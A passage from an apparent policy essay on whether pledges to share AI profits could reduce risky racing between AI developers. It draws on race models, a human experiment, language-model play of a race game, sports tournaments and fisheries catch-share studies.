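| Danger, $h$ | Both race | Both keep pace with safety research | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
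| 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.222 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.213 | 0.222 | Racing or restraint |
| 1.2 | 0.192 | 0.222 | Restraint, but not constant racing |

In the first row, pooling profits would not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when danger is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, as they do here, racing maximizes the total profit of two tied firms. Two firms that split everything equally would therefore still race.

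Danger that is low in this sense can still be intolerable to everyone outside the firms. At $h = 0.2$, firms that race forever are certain to cause a disaster eventually, after five units of time on average. They accept this risk because they care little about later profits and because of the hazard externality that Gan describes.

A pledge has the most to offer in the middle region, where the firms would prefer restraint but may be stuck in a race. As an illustration that goes beyond the published model, suppose each firm receives a fraction $S$ of its rival's profits. A firm slightly ahead then gives up less by slowing down, and the upper cutoff falls to

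$$(1-g)\left[\alpha - S(\alpha+\beta)\right]$$

With the numbers above, a share of one third lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.5, the same as the lower cutoff. Constant racing would then no longer be an equilibrium anywhere in the old middle region. Faster safety research would also help, because both cutoffs contain the factor $1-g$, so raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.75 halves them.

Tan's result that shared danger does not affect a developer's decision applies when the developer expects its rival to deploy anyway, so it need not conflict with the third region. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm determines how far capability is ahead of safety, so both firms are safer if the leader slows down, and the rival may slow down in response.

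Public statements by two lab leaders fit the middle region best. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, reports that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements committed neither of them to anything, and a leader who wanted to race could have given the same answers.

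If both leaders meant what they said, their main problem may be trust. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version of its model in which each firm suspects that its rival might be one that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A promised share does not change the behavior of a rival that never stops, and it pays nothing after the disaster.

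### Laggards with something to gain

When rivals are unequal, the one behind often determines how dangerous the race becomes. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait to learn more. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

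Lower enmity never makes this race more dangerous, at least if the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. The authors see enmity as the reason to cut corners. If enmity is moderate, a lagging state waits until it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows, it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

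The benefit comes in steps, however, and a pledge that falls short of the next step may achieve nothing. Consider two tied states that could each deploy a weaker version now or wait until one of them can deploy safely. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so waiting costs $e/2$ on average compared with a certain win. Suppose deploying now ends the race with probability $a$, either in victory or in disaster, and causes a disaster with probability $\delta$. Deploying is then better than waiting if

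$$\frac{e\,a}{2} > \delta$$

For example, with $\delta = 1$ percent and $a = 14$ percent, the states wait only if effective enmity is at most one seventh. If enmity starts at 1 and is entirely about money, the winner has to promise its rival 46 percent of the prize for the states to wait. Promising a third would halve effective enmity, but tied states would still deploy early.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire, and is more likely to when enmity is low. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state uses it before reaching full knowledge. If researchers bring that chance down to just under 17 percent, both states use it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. At higher enmity, states would have used the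 dangerous version anyway, so making it safer would have reduced the risk. A pledge that lowers enmity could therefore make small safety improvements less valuable, although the race would still be no more dangerous than it would be without the pledge.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difference between leaders and laggards. In its model, two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause for safety. A pausing state develops with maximum safety and can still win. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. The harm from a catastrophe is $C$, measured in units of what the winner gains. The gap between winning and losing, called the winner's advantage, plays the same role as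 enmity.

If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

$$C \ge \frac{e}{1-s}\left[1-\exp\bigl(-m(1-s)\bigr)\right](1-q) - 1$$

where $s$ is 0.85, $m$ is the decisiveness of the race and $q$ is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The more likely a state is to lose, the worse a catastrophe must be before it agrees to pause. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for a state whose rival races, to a decisiveness of 10. These figures are illustrations. In the unequal case, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused or both raced.

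| Outcome | Needed cost of catastrophe, $e = 1$ | Needed cost of catastrophe, $e = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states can agree to pause | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal states pause whatever the other does | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| The leader pauses even if the laggard races | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Both leader and laggard pause | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier in every row, but it does not fully offset inequality. At an enmity of 0.7, an unequal pair still needs a worse catastrophe to reach a mutual pause than an equal pair does at an enmity of 1. But inequality has the advantage that the outcome does not depend on trust. Between 1.6 and 8.9 in the middle column, equal states may either pause or race, depending on how far they trust each other. When one state clearly leads, it pauses above 1.4 whatever the laggard does, and the laggard joins it above 3.6.

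Giving the loser 23 percent of the prize would lower enmity from 1 to 0.7. It would also make winning less valuable relative to a catastrophe, so the costs in the last column would be nearly a quarter lower measured against the original prize.

Some of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organized a call to prohibit superintelligence. Their argument that a pause is becoming more attractive depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. They infer this from polls, open letters and new safety institutions, none of which shows what a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

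Uncertainty about who will win can reduce corner-cutting as much as a pledge does. In the same formula, halving decisiveness from 10 to 5 lowers the first figure in the table from 1.6 to 0.8, as does lowering enmity to 0.7. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. A pledge may therefore seem unnecessary while the route to a technology is unclear, even though that is when the parties are most likely to sign it.

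A pledge could also fail because one developer stays outside it. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analyzes players who compete through an activity that destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If AI development works this way, a pledge that softens the loss for every firm except the most reckless one would have no effect.

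### More competitors

Naudé and Dimitri argue in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that a winner-take-all contest discourages firms that are unlikely to win. In their model, teams must invest in research to compete, and only the most competitive take part. A promised payment to losers could bring in firms that would otherwise stay out.

For example, consider the 2013 race with firms that do not know their capabilities, $\mu = 0.5$, and an entry cost of 10 percent of the prize. Without sharing, two firms enter. Each expects 12.5 percent of the prize, which covers the entry cost, but a third firm would lower each firm's expectation to 5.6 percent, which does not. With two firms, the risk of disaster is 75 percent.

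If every loser receives half as much as the winner keeps, effective enmity is 0.5, and the risk with two firms would fall to 50 percent. But each of three firms could now expect a payoff of 0.111, so a third firm enters and the risk settles at 67 percent, which cancels two thirds of the improvement.

The third firm would stay out if the pledge instead set aside a third of the prize for all the losers together. A single loser would receive as much as before, but two losers would have to split it, so a third firm would expect a payoff of only 0.074. The risk would then remain at 50 percent. Splitting the share would also weaken the pledge in a race that already had many firms.

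Economists disagree about whether extra competitors are dangerous at all. Extra competitors increase the danger in the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who include Polborn. Dziuda, one of its authors, explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms join a race they expect to lose money on because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In Polborn's own model of an unknown threshold, by contrast, having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but each additional competitor makes all of them less reckless.

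The cost of building frontier AI may limit how many firms enter the race to claim a share. Naudé and Dimitri expect few teams to compete for artificial general intelligence because the task is so difficult. But entry depends on the cost of qualifying for a share, which could be much lower than the cost of having a real chance to win. A pledge that paid any registered AI company would attract firms with no serious research program.

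New entrants don't reduce safety if the firms divide the whole prize equally, because no firm then gains by finishing first. But in the example above, firms would keep entering until there were ten, and together they would spend as much on entering as the prize was worth. The original two would do better to agree on who the members are before they agree on the share.

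## One race game played by simulated populations, people and language models

In the models so far, developers work out the best reply to their rivals. Real companies may instead copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds a race game around this idea. Han and other researchers have since run nearly the same game with paid participants and with language models. None of these studies varied how the winner and loser divide the prize, so the figures for sharing below are calculated from the game's payoffs, not observed.

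### Rounds, setbacks and imitation

Two developers each have to complete $W$ steps of development. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe one skips its precautions and completes $v > 1$ steps. Whoever finishes first wins the prize $B$, and developers that finish together split it. An unsafe winner suffers a setback with probability $\rho$ and loses everything it has earned. Developers also earn a little each round from their intermediate products, and safe ones spend a little on precautions.

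The game compares average earnings per round. An unsafe developer needs only $W/v$ rounds to finish, so its prize averages $vB/W$ per round, as Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. If the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the payoffs in units of $B/W$ are

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
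|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Unsafe | $(1-\rho)v$ | $(1-\rho)v/2$ |

The simulated population has 100 developers that keep meeting in pairs. From time to time, a developer with average earnings $f_A$ looks at another with earnings $f_B$ and copies its strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\beta\,(f_B-f_A)\right]}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly success attracts imitators. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, which keeps the population from settling on one strategy forever.

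If everyone is safe, each developer earns $1/2$. If everyone is unsafe, each earns $(1-\rho)v/2$. Safety is therefore better for all the developers when

$$\rho > 1-\frac{1}{v}$$

That does not mean safety will spread. In a large population, the strategy that wins out is the one that earns more when half the developers use each. A safe developer in such a population earns $1/2$ against half of its rivals and nothing against the rest, for an average of $1/4$. An unsafe developer averages $3(1-\rho)v/4$. Safety therefore spreads only when

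$$\rho > 1-\frac{1}{3v}$$

Between these two limits, developers would all be better off if they all played safe, but unsafe play spreads. At $v = 1.5$, the limits are setback risks of 33 and 78 percent. In the simulations, unsafe developers dominate at a risk of 60 percent and safe ones at 90 percent. Han and colleagues also added developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation between people in many repeated games, but it doesn't change the limits in this one, because an unsafe rival already has the lead by the time the other developer copies it.

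More competitors widen the range. With $n$ developers in each race, the upper limit is $1 - 1/(nH_nv)$, where $H_n$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. For five developers at $v = 1.5$, the upper limit is 94 percent and the lower limit is still 33 percent.

### Adding a loser's share

As an illustration, suppose that an unsafe winner that avoids a setback pays its safe rival a fraction $S$ of the prize. The safe developer then earns $(1-\rho)vS$ instead of nothing, and the unsafe one earns $(1-\rho)v(1-S)$. Ties work as before. In an evenly divided population, safety earns more when

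$$\frac{1}{2} + (1-\rho)vS > (1-\rho)v(1-S) + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{2}$$

which simplifies to

$$\rho > 1-\frac{1}{v(3-4S)}$$

The lower limit stays at $1-1/v$ because it comes from comparing a population of safe developers with a population of unsafe ones, and every race within either population ends in a tie.

The table gives the upper limit at $v = 1.5$. The last column adds back the small sums from the original payoff matrix, with a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps, a market worth 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. This raises the lower limit from 33 to 34 percent.

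| Loser's share | Upper limit, prize only | Upper limit, original payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 10 percent | 74% | 74% |
| 25 percent | 67% | 67% |
| 40 percent | 52% | 53% |
| 50 percent | 33% | 35% |

The first quarter of the prize lowers the upper limit by 11 percentage points, and the second quarter lowers it by 33. This is the same pattern as in the models of calculating developers, where the last part of a pledge also helped most. The upper limit depends on the pledge only through effective enmity, $e'$:

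$$1-\frac{2-e'}{v(2+e')}$$

So donating to good causes can also narrow the range, if developers value the causes. With a donation enmity of 0.25, donating half the prize reduces effective enmity from 1 to 0.57 and the upper limit from 78 to 63 percent. If no developer values the causes, the limit stays at 78 percent.

A share below one half makes it easier for safety to spread but does not remove the unsafe equilibrium. A developer facing an unsafe rival earns $(1-\rho)v/2$ by being unsafe too and $(1-\rho)vS$ by staying safe, so it earns more by matching the rival whenever $S$ is less than $1/2$. Alder and Birch had this problem with a 30 percent share. In the evolutionary game, a population can still leave the unsafe equilibrium if enough developers happen to experiment with safety at once that being safe starts to earn more.

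With more developers, the same share has less effect. If five developers race and set aside a quarter of the prize for all the losers together, the upper limit falls only from 94 to 89 percent.

The lower limit also takes only the developers into account. Han and colleagues considered setbacks that also hurt the unsafe developer's rival, and found the same limits when the prize dominates, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost nothing to lose from a setback. Harm to outsiders would matter much more. If each setback harmed outsiders ten times as much as it harmed the developer, safety would be better for society at any risk above 3 percent. An equal split would then still leave a range from 3 to 33 percent in which unsafe play spreads.

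Sharing has little effect when the prize is far away. In a race of a million steps, a prize of 10,000 averages 0.01 units per round, while the market pays 4. Developers in such a race earn nearly all their income from current products, so a pledge to share only the final prize would hardly change their earnings.

Companies could plausibly pick up habits, such as shorter testing periods, by imitating successful competitors. But imitation requires many races and survivors to copy, and there would be no survivors or further races after a global catastrophe. The results also depend on the assumption that everyone competes with everyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues find much less unsafe play when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, so the limits above may be too pessimistic for an industry with a few influential firms.

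### Rewards, penalties and promises

Developers could also help each other during the race instead of sharing the prize afterwards. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that speed up any rival that plays safe, which slows their own progress somewhat. This could mean exchanging staff or knowledge. If each developer gains a net half step per round, the upper limit at $v = 1.5$ falls to 67 percent, as it does with a loser's share of one quarter.

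But voluntary help, unlike a binding pledge, allows free riding. Safe developers that accept help but give none always earn more than the helpers, so helpers remain rare. Helpers still reduce unsafe play, because they can displace unsafe developers before being displaced by free riders.

Penalties that slow unsafe developers reduce unsafe play over a wider range of conditions than rewards do. But they can also suppress fast development when the risk is below the lower limit, where developing fast would earn all the developers more. In the game, a loser's share of up to one half cannot do this, because the upper limit never falls below the lower one, but a larger share can. With a 60 percent share and $v = 1.5$, safe play spreads even if there is no risk of a setback.

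Voluntary safety agreements do better than blanket penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021). An agreement to play safe takes effect only if both developers accept it. A developer that refuses may play unsafe without punishment, but one that signs and then plays unsafe loses speed. These agreements improve the outcome for developers throughout the short races the paper studies, and nobody needs to know the setback risk in advance.

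The promise in that paper is about conduct, although the paper gives windfall profits as an example of the prize. Its enforcement method, slowing down cheats during the race, would not work for a promise to share the prize, because a winner that refuses to pay has already finished.

### What people did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment in which people played the game online for money. Each participant ran a company that competed against one other participant's. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Players could see each other's past choices and progress.

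A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round paid little by comparison. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When an Unsafe player faced a Safe one, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment: 97 at the 10 percent maximum, 104 at 60 percent and 139 at 90 percent.

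The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict how they played, but these attitudes predicted almost nothing. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a 10 percent level, at which participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often, 64 percent of the time.

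The simulated populations behave very differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the predictions of the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment. When imitation strongly favors success, the model predicts Unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could get the model close to the human data only by making imitation very weak and random choices common. If people hardly react when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, they may also react much less to a loser's share than the sharp limits in the formulas suggest.

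After the registered tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was people's tendency to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simpler regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply. In some pairs, both players were reckless from the start, which may explain part of this association. In the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate is less than half as large as in the full main regression and falls just short of statistical significance.

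The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant only when the analysis also accounts for first moves. For people who had just played Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction. Position is also hard to separate from habit, since players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

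If people do mostly respond to an opponent's recklessness with their own, a pledge that made the opening moves a little safer could have a larger effect later in the race. Unlike some tournament experiments, this one never varied the gap between first and second prize, so it can't show whether a pledge would do that.

The payoffs do show how much a loser's share would have changed the incentives. The table covers a player whose opponent always chooses Unsafe in a race of nine rounds, the expected length. As in the earlier illustration, a winner that avoids a setback gives half the prize to the loser.

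| Maximum setback risk | Always Unsafe as well | Always Safe, no sharing | Always Safe, loser gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 61.2 | 5.4 | 50.4 |
| 60 percent | 27.2 | 5.4 | 25.4 |
| 90 percent | 6.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 |

At the middle level of risk, matching a reckless opponent's Unsafe play earns five times as much as staying Safe. Splitting the final prize equally would reduce this advantage to less than 2 points but not eliminate it, because Unsafe play also earns more in each round, and the split would not change those earnings.

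The experiment also let a player who finished second keep all its round earnings, however often it had played Unsafe and whatever happened to the winner. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player facing an Unsafe opponent could do well by deliberately staying half a step behind. The loser of a real AI race would not be protected from a disaster that the winner caused.

### What language models did

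Pham and colleagues gave the game to language models in August 2026, with the same prize rule. In the two-player comparison, seven models each played against copies of themselves. The share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

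Behavior differed even where averages were similar. The researchers identified eleven common patterns in the opening rounds across all the races. People produced all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it reacted to risk far more strongly than people did.

Before interpreting any of this, Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, 685 questions.

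| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could recall the rules but could not use them to keep track of a race. It did worst at calculating the expected payoff, which a player would need to respond sensibly to a loser's share. The seven models in the comparison with people did not take this test. Some of them are much more capable than Qwen2.5-7B and may well have understood the game, but the study does not establish this.

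Changes in wording also affected play, even when the rules stayed the same. When the researchers showed players the correct arithmetic for the current round, the rate of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, though the margins of error overlap. In another test, they presented the same game through eight different stories, with the choices labeled P and Q instead of Safe and Unsafe. The rate of Unsafe play differed by up to 34 percentage points between stories, and whether the story mattered depended on which letter stood for Safe. The players in that test had failed the comprehension check, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5 percent of the time.

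Instructions about character had an even larger effect. The researchers described each company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, however, had almost no relation to how they played.

This makes the models weak evidence about how AI developers would behave. A company's attitude to risk comes from its investors, staff and competitive position, while a sentence in the prompt can set a model's attitude in this game. The models also had no money at stake, and each played against a copy of itself, unlike real rivals. If researchers added a loser's share to the instructions and a model became more careful, they would still have to show that it was responding to the payoffs and not to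 the cooperative connotations of the word "share."

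## Evidence from tournaments and fisheries

The race-game studies left open whether a smaller advantage for the winner makes people more careful. Laboratory tournaments and professional sport offer some evidence, and commercial fishing offers more.

### Laboratory tournaments

In *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) paid undergraduates to compete in anonymous pairs over twelve rounds. Each student chose a number that stood for effort, and higher numbers cost more. The experimenters added a random number to each choice, and the student with the higher total won the larger of two prizes.

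Suppose an effort of $x$ costs $x^2/k$ and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-a$ and $a$. For two equal players, extra effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of $1/(2a)$ and raises the cost at a rate of $2x/k$. In equilibrium these balance:

$$\frac{\text{prize spread}}{2a} = \frac{2x}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{k \times \text{prize spread}}{4a}$$

Effort is therefore proportional to the prize spread. Giving the loser a 30 percent share cut the spread between Alder and Birch from 100 to 40, and the same cut here would reduce effort by 60 percent. The students' average effort settled near the predicted level, although individuals varied widely. Students with a cost disadvantage tried harder than the theory predicts.

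This evidence supports the first step of the sharing argument, that people put less effort into winning when the reward for winning is smaller. It does not show that they become more careful. An AI company that is less eager to win might spend longer on safety, or it might do less work of every kind.

*Risk-Taking Tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) reports an experiment in which two participants chose simultaneously between a safe option and a risky one, and the better result won. The experiment varied the size of one player's head start and how strongly the outcomes of the two players' gambles were correlated. In theory, when the gambles are independent, a player who is well behind has reason to take the risk and the leader has reason to play safe. When the gambles are correlated, the leader can protect its lead by copying the other player's gamble, so leaders may no longer play safe.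 Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

In a game like this, however, the size of the prize spread should not affect risk-taking at all. If $q$ is a player's chance of winning, the player expects

$$\text{loser's prize} + q \times \text{prize spread}$$

and the choice with the highest $q$ is best whether the spread is 100 or 1. Sharing works in the AI models because a disaster destroys the loser's payment along with the winner's. A failed gamble in this kind of tournament only costs the gambler the first prize. The experiment supports the claim that relative position drives risk-taking, but it does not test whether a smaller gap between prizes would reduce it.

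Investors acting alone tend to take fewer risks when they see their results often, but Eriksen and Kvaløy's *Myopic Risk-Taking in Tournaments* (2014) found that participants competing against each other took more. If AI developers react the same way, frequent public rankings of their models could encourage risk-taking that a pledge to share gains would then have to offset.

According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, this literature shows that people often take more risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they have little chance of winning, though the effect varies with the rules and with the player's standing, gender and earlier results.

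### Racing drivers and weightlifters

Motor racing is a better test of whether the prize spread affects risk, because a driver who crashes loses more than a place in the results. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) used data from two American series, NASCAR and IMSA, to compare events whose prize money fell steeply from the top places with events that paid more evenly. Where the spread was wider, drivers performed better and drove less safely. The effect on performance leveled off at the widest spreads, and the total prize money made little difference.

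Of the tournament studies, this one comes nearest to the central claim about sharing, because it links the gap between prizes to physical danger. But organizers don't set prizes at random, and an event with a steep prize structure may also have a faster track, a stronger field or more prestige. The leveling off is consistent with several of the AI models, which also predict that the first small cut in a very large spread achieves little, although performance and safety need not follow the same curve.

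Weightlifters announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can observe the intended risk separately from the result. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used records of professional competitions and found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while leaders and those far behind took less. Lifters near the top also failed more often than their ability would suggest, even though they had the most to gain.

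This result fits the public-information version of the 2013 race model better than the private-information version, in which the weakest team takes the most risks. The study compares lifters by rank and does not test the effect of smaller prizes for winning. At most, it suggests that a pledge would have the most corner-cutting to prevent when the leading developers are close together.

### The race to fish

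To protect a fish stock, regulators often cap the whole fleet's catch for the year and close the season once the boats reach the cap. Each crew then has to catch its fish before somebody else does. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith explain in *Slowing the race to fish* that a fleet-wide cap doesn't remove the incentive to race and can make it stronger.

The West Coast fishery for sablefish, a deep-water species, became an extreme case. Its main season lasted only five days in 1996, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *LEFG Sablefish Permit Stacking Program Review* (2014). A crew that waited out one stormy day lost a fifth of its season. Short seasons also encouraged crews to overload their boats and put off maintenance.

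Catch shares remove this pressure by giving each boat or permit holder a fixed part of the total catch in advance. A 2001 federal rule, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries off West Coast States and in the Western Pacific*, made this change for sablefish and listed greater safety among its aims. Within a few years the season lasted seven months, long enough for each crew to catch its limit whenever it chose.

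Managers had sorted permits into three tiers by past catch, and a top-tier permit carried 3.85 times the limit of a bottom-tier one. The race could end despite these unequal shares because no boat's share depended on how quickly it fished. A sharing pledge might likewise give a strong AI company more than a weak one and still slow the race, provided that neither gets much more by finishing first.

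### Trips in dangerous weather

Pfeiffer and Gratz, in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016), tested whether sablefish crews became more careful under catch shares. Serious accidents are too rare to compare reliably from year to year, so they looked at how often boats set out in high winds. The average annual rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent.

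NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent. That figure is much less reliable. The Pacific Fishery Management Council notes that no year had more than four reported incidents, so chance events could look like a trend. The Coast Guard's databases also did not record which fishery a boat was working in, so the researchers had to infer it from the date, place and permit.

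Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, in *A Safer Catch?* (2022), extended the test to eight US fisheries. Where they could, they compared each one with a similar fishery that had not gone through the same change. They counted a day as windy if the average wind at the port passed a regional threshold. The threshold was higher in Alaska, where boats are built for rough seas, than in the Gulf of Mexico. For sablefish, they estimated that the rate of high-wind trips fell by about 40 percent, roughly half the decline estimated in 2016.

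The table gives their results, with the two Gulf percentages calculated from their coefficients.

| Fishery | Season before, days | Season after, days | Change in rate of high-wind trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and tanner crab, Alaska | 16 | 229 | Down by about half |
| Sablefish, West Coast | 8 | 214 | Down 40% |
| Red snapper, Gulf of Mexico | 99 | 365 | Down 37% |
| Grouper and tilefish, Gulf of Mexico | 365 | 365 | Down 28% |
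| Scallops, Atlantic | 365 | 365 | Down 24% |
| Red king crab, Alaska | 4.5 | 93 | No significant change |
| Pacific whiting, West Coast | 161 | 199 | No significant change |
| Groundfish trawl, West Coast | 365 | 365 | Up by more than 50% |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The crab fisheries had no suitable comparison group. In the Gulf and in the groundfish fishery, trends already differed from those in the comparison fisheries before the change. For snow and tanner crab, the paper's text gives a fall of 44 percent, but its coefficient implies 55 percent.

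Risk fell most in the fisheries that had been racing hardest, with king crab the main exception. King crab boats had far more time after the change, but they still hurried to finish before the snow crab season. Many whiting boats likewise had to leave for Alaska to catch pollock. The groundfish boats had not been racing, because two-month catch limits already spread their trips over the year. When those limits ended, they concentrated their fishing in a shorter period, perhaps to free time for crab, shrimp and salmon, where nobody had a guaranteed share. Pfeiffer and colleagues did not formally test these explanations, because eight fisheries were too few.

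The groundfish result suggests that developers may keep racing if a sharing pledge covers only part of what they compete for. An AI company with a guaranteed share of the final prize might still rush to win this year's customers or its next round of investment.

### What a day of waiting costs

Pfeiffer and colleagues also measured the incentive, as the extra revenue needed to make a boat as willing to leave port on a windy day as on a calm one. They modeled the decision to leave port, on each day a boat could have fished, as depending on expected revenue and whether the wind was high. They then divided the effect of wind by the effect of revenue.

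For scallop boats, this sum was about $2,300 before catch shares and $6,000 afterwards. The direct effect of high wind hardly changed, but the effect of expected revenue fell by more than half, so the prospect of a good catch on a particular day had less influence on whether boats went out. This matches the sharing argument's prediction. The crews seem no more afraid of the weather than before, but they lose less by waiting.

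During a two-year transition, regulators capped the scallop fleet's catch each quarter but did not yet divide it among the boats. The sum fell to about $1,500, the lowest of the three periods. This fits the idea that a collective limit without individual shares makes delay more expensive. However, boats took somewhat fewer trips in windy weather during the transition, possibly because many of the hardest-racing boats no longer qualified to fish.

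For whiting boats, the sum rose from about $3,900 to $14,300, but the rate of high-wind trips did not change significantly. Reducing the penalty for waiting may not increase caution if something else sets the schedule.

The sablefish fishery also provides a comparison within single years. Congress put a moratorium on new individual quota programs in 1996, so for several years managers held a short race and then a "mop-up" season in which each boat had a small fixed allowance. The rate of high-wind trips was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons than in the races. Largely the same crews fished in both, so a change in who was fishing is unlikely to explain the difference. But the mop-up allowance was enough for only one or two trips, which made it especially easy to wait for better weather.

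Regulators in the Gulf of Mexico introduced shares in two steps, which gives a rough idea of what partial sharing does. They started with red snapper in 2007 and added grouper and tilefish in 2010. Many boats caught both groups, often on the same trip. Across all these trips, the coefficients imply that the rate of high-wind trips fell by about 7 percent after the first step and 31 percent after both. This fits the prediction that the last part of a pledge helps most, but crews may also have needed time to adjust, and the comparison with South Atlantic boats is imperfect.

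### Longer seasons in 39 fisheries

The weather studies cover eight fisheries. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether catch shares slow fishing down across 39 US fisheries. They matched each one to a control fishery without catch shares and compared the two before and after the switch to catch shares. They measured the spread of landings over the year with a Gini coefficient of monthly landings, which is 0 when boats land the same amount every month and approaches 1 when they land nearly everything at once. They estimated the average effect both by pooling all the data and by combining the separate estimates for each pair.

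Both methods gave strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons on average. The researchers had set out to study fish prices, but found that nobody had systematically tested whether catch shares had this effect. They acknowledge that critics had reason to suspect groupthink among fisheries economists, who had believed in catch shares for decades based on selected examples.

In some individual fisheries, the season became shorter instead. *More Value From the Same Fish* (Birkenbach, 2018) reports that New England's haddock season became shorter while its cod season became longer. The exceptions tended to be less valuable species that boats caught alongside more valuable ones. A crew that spreads out its fishing for the more valuable species may have to fit the other into less time.

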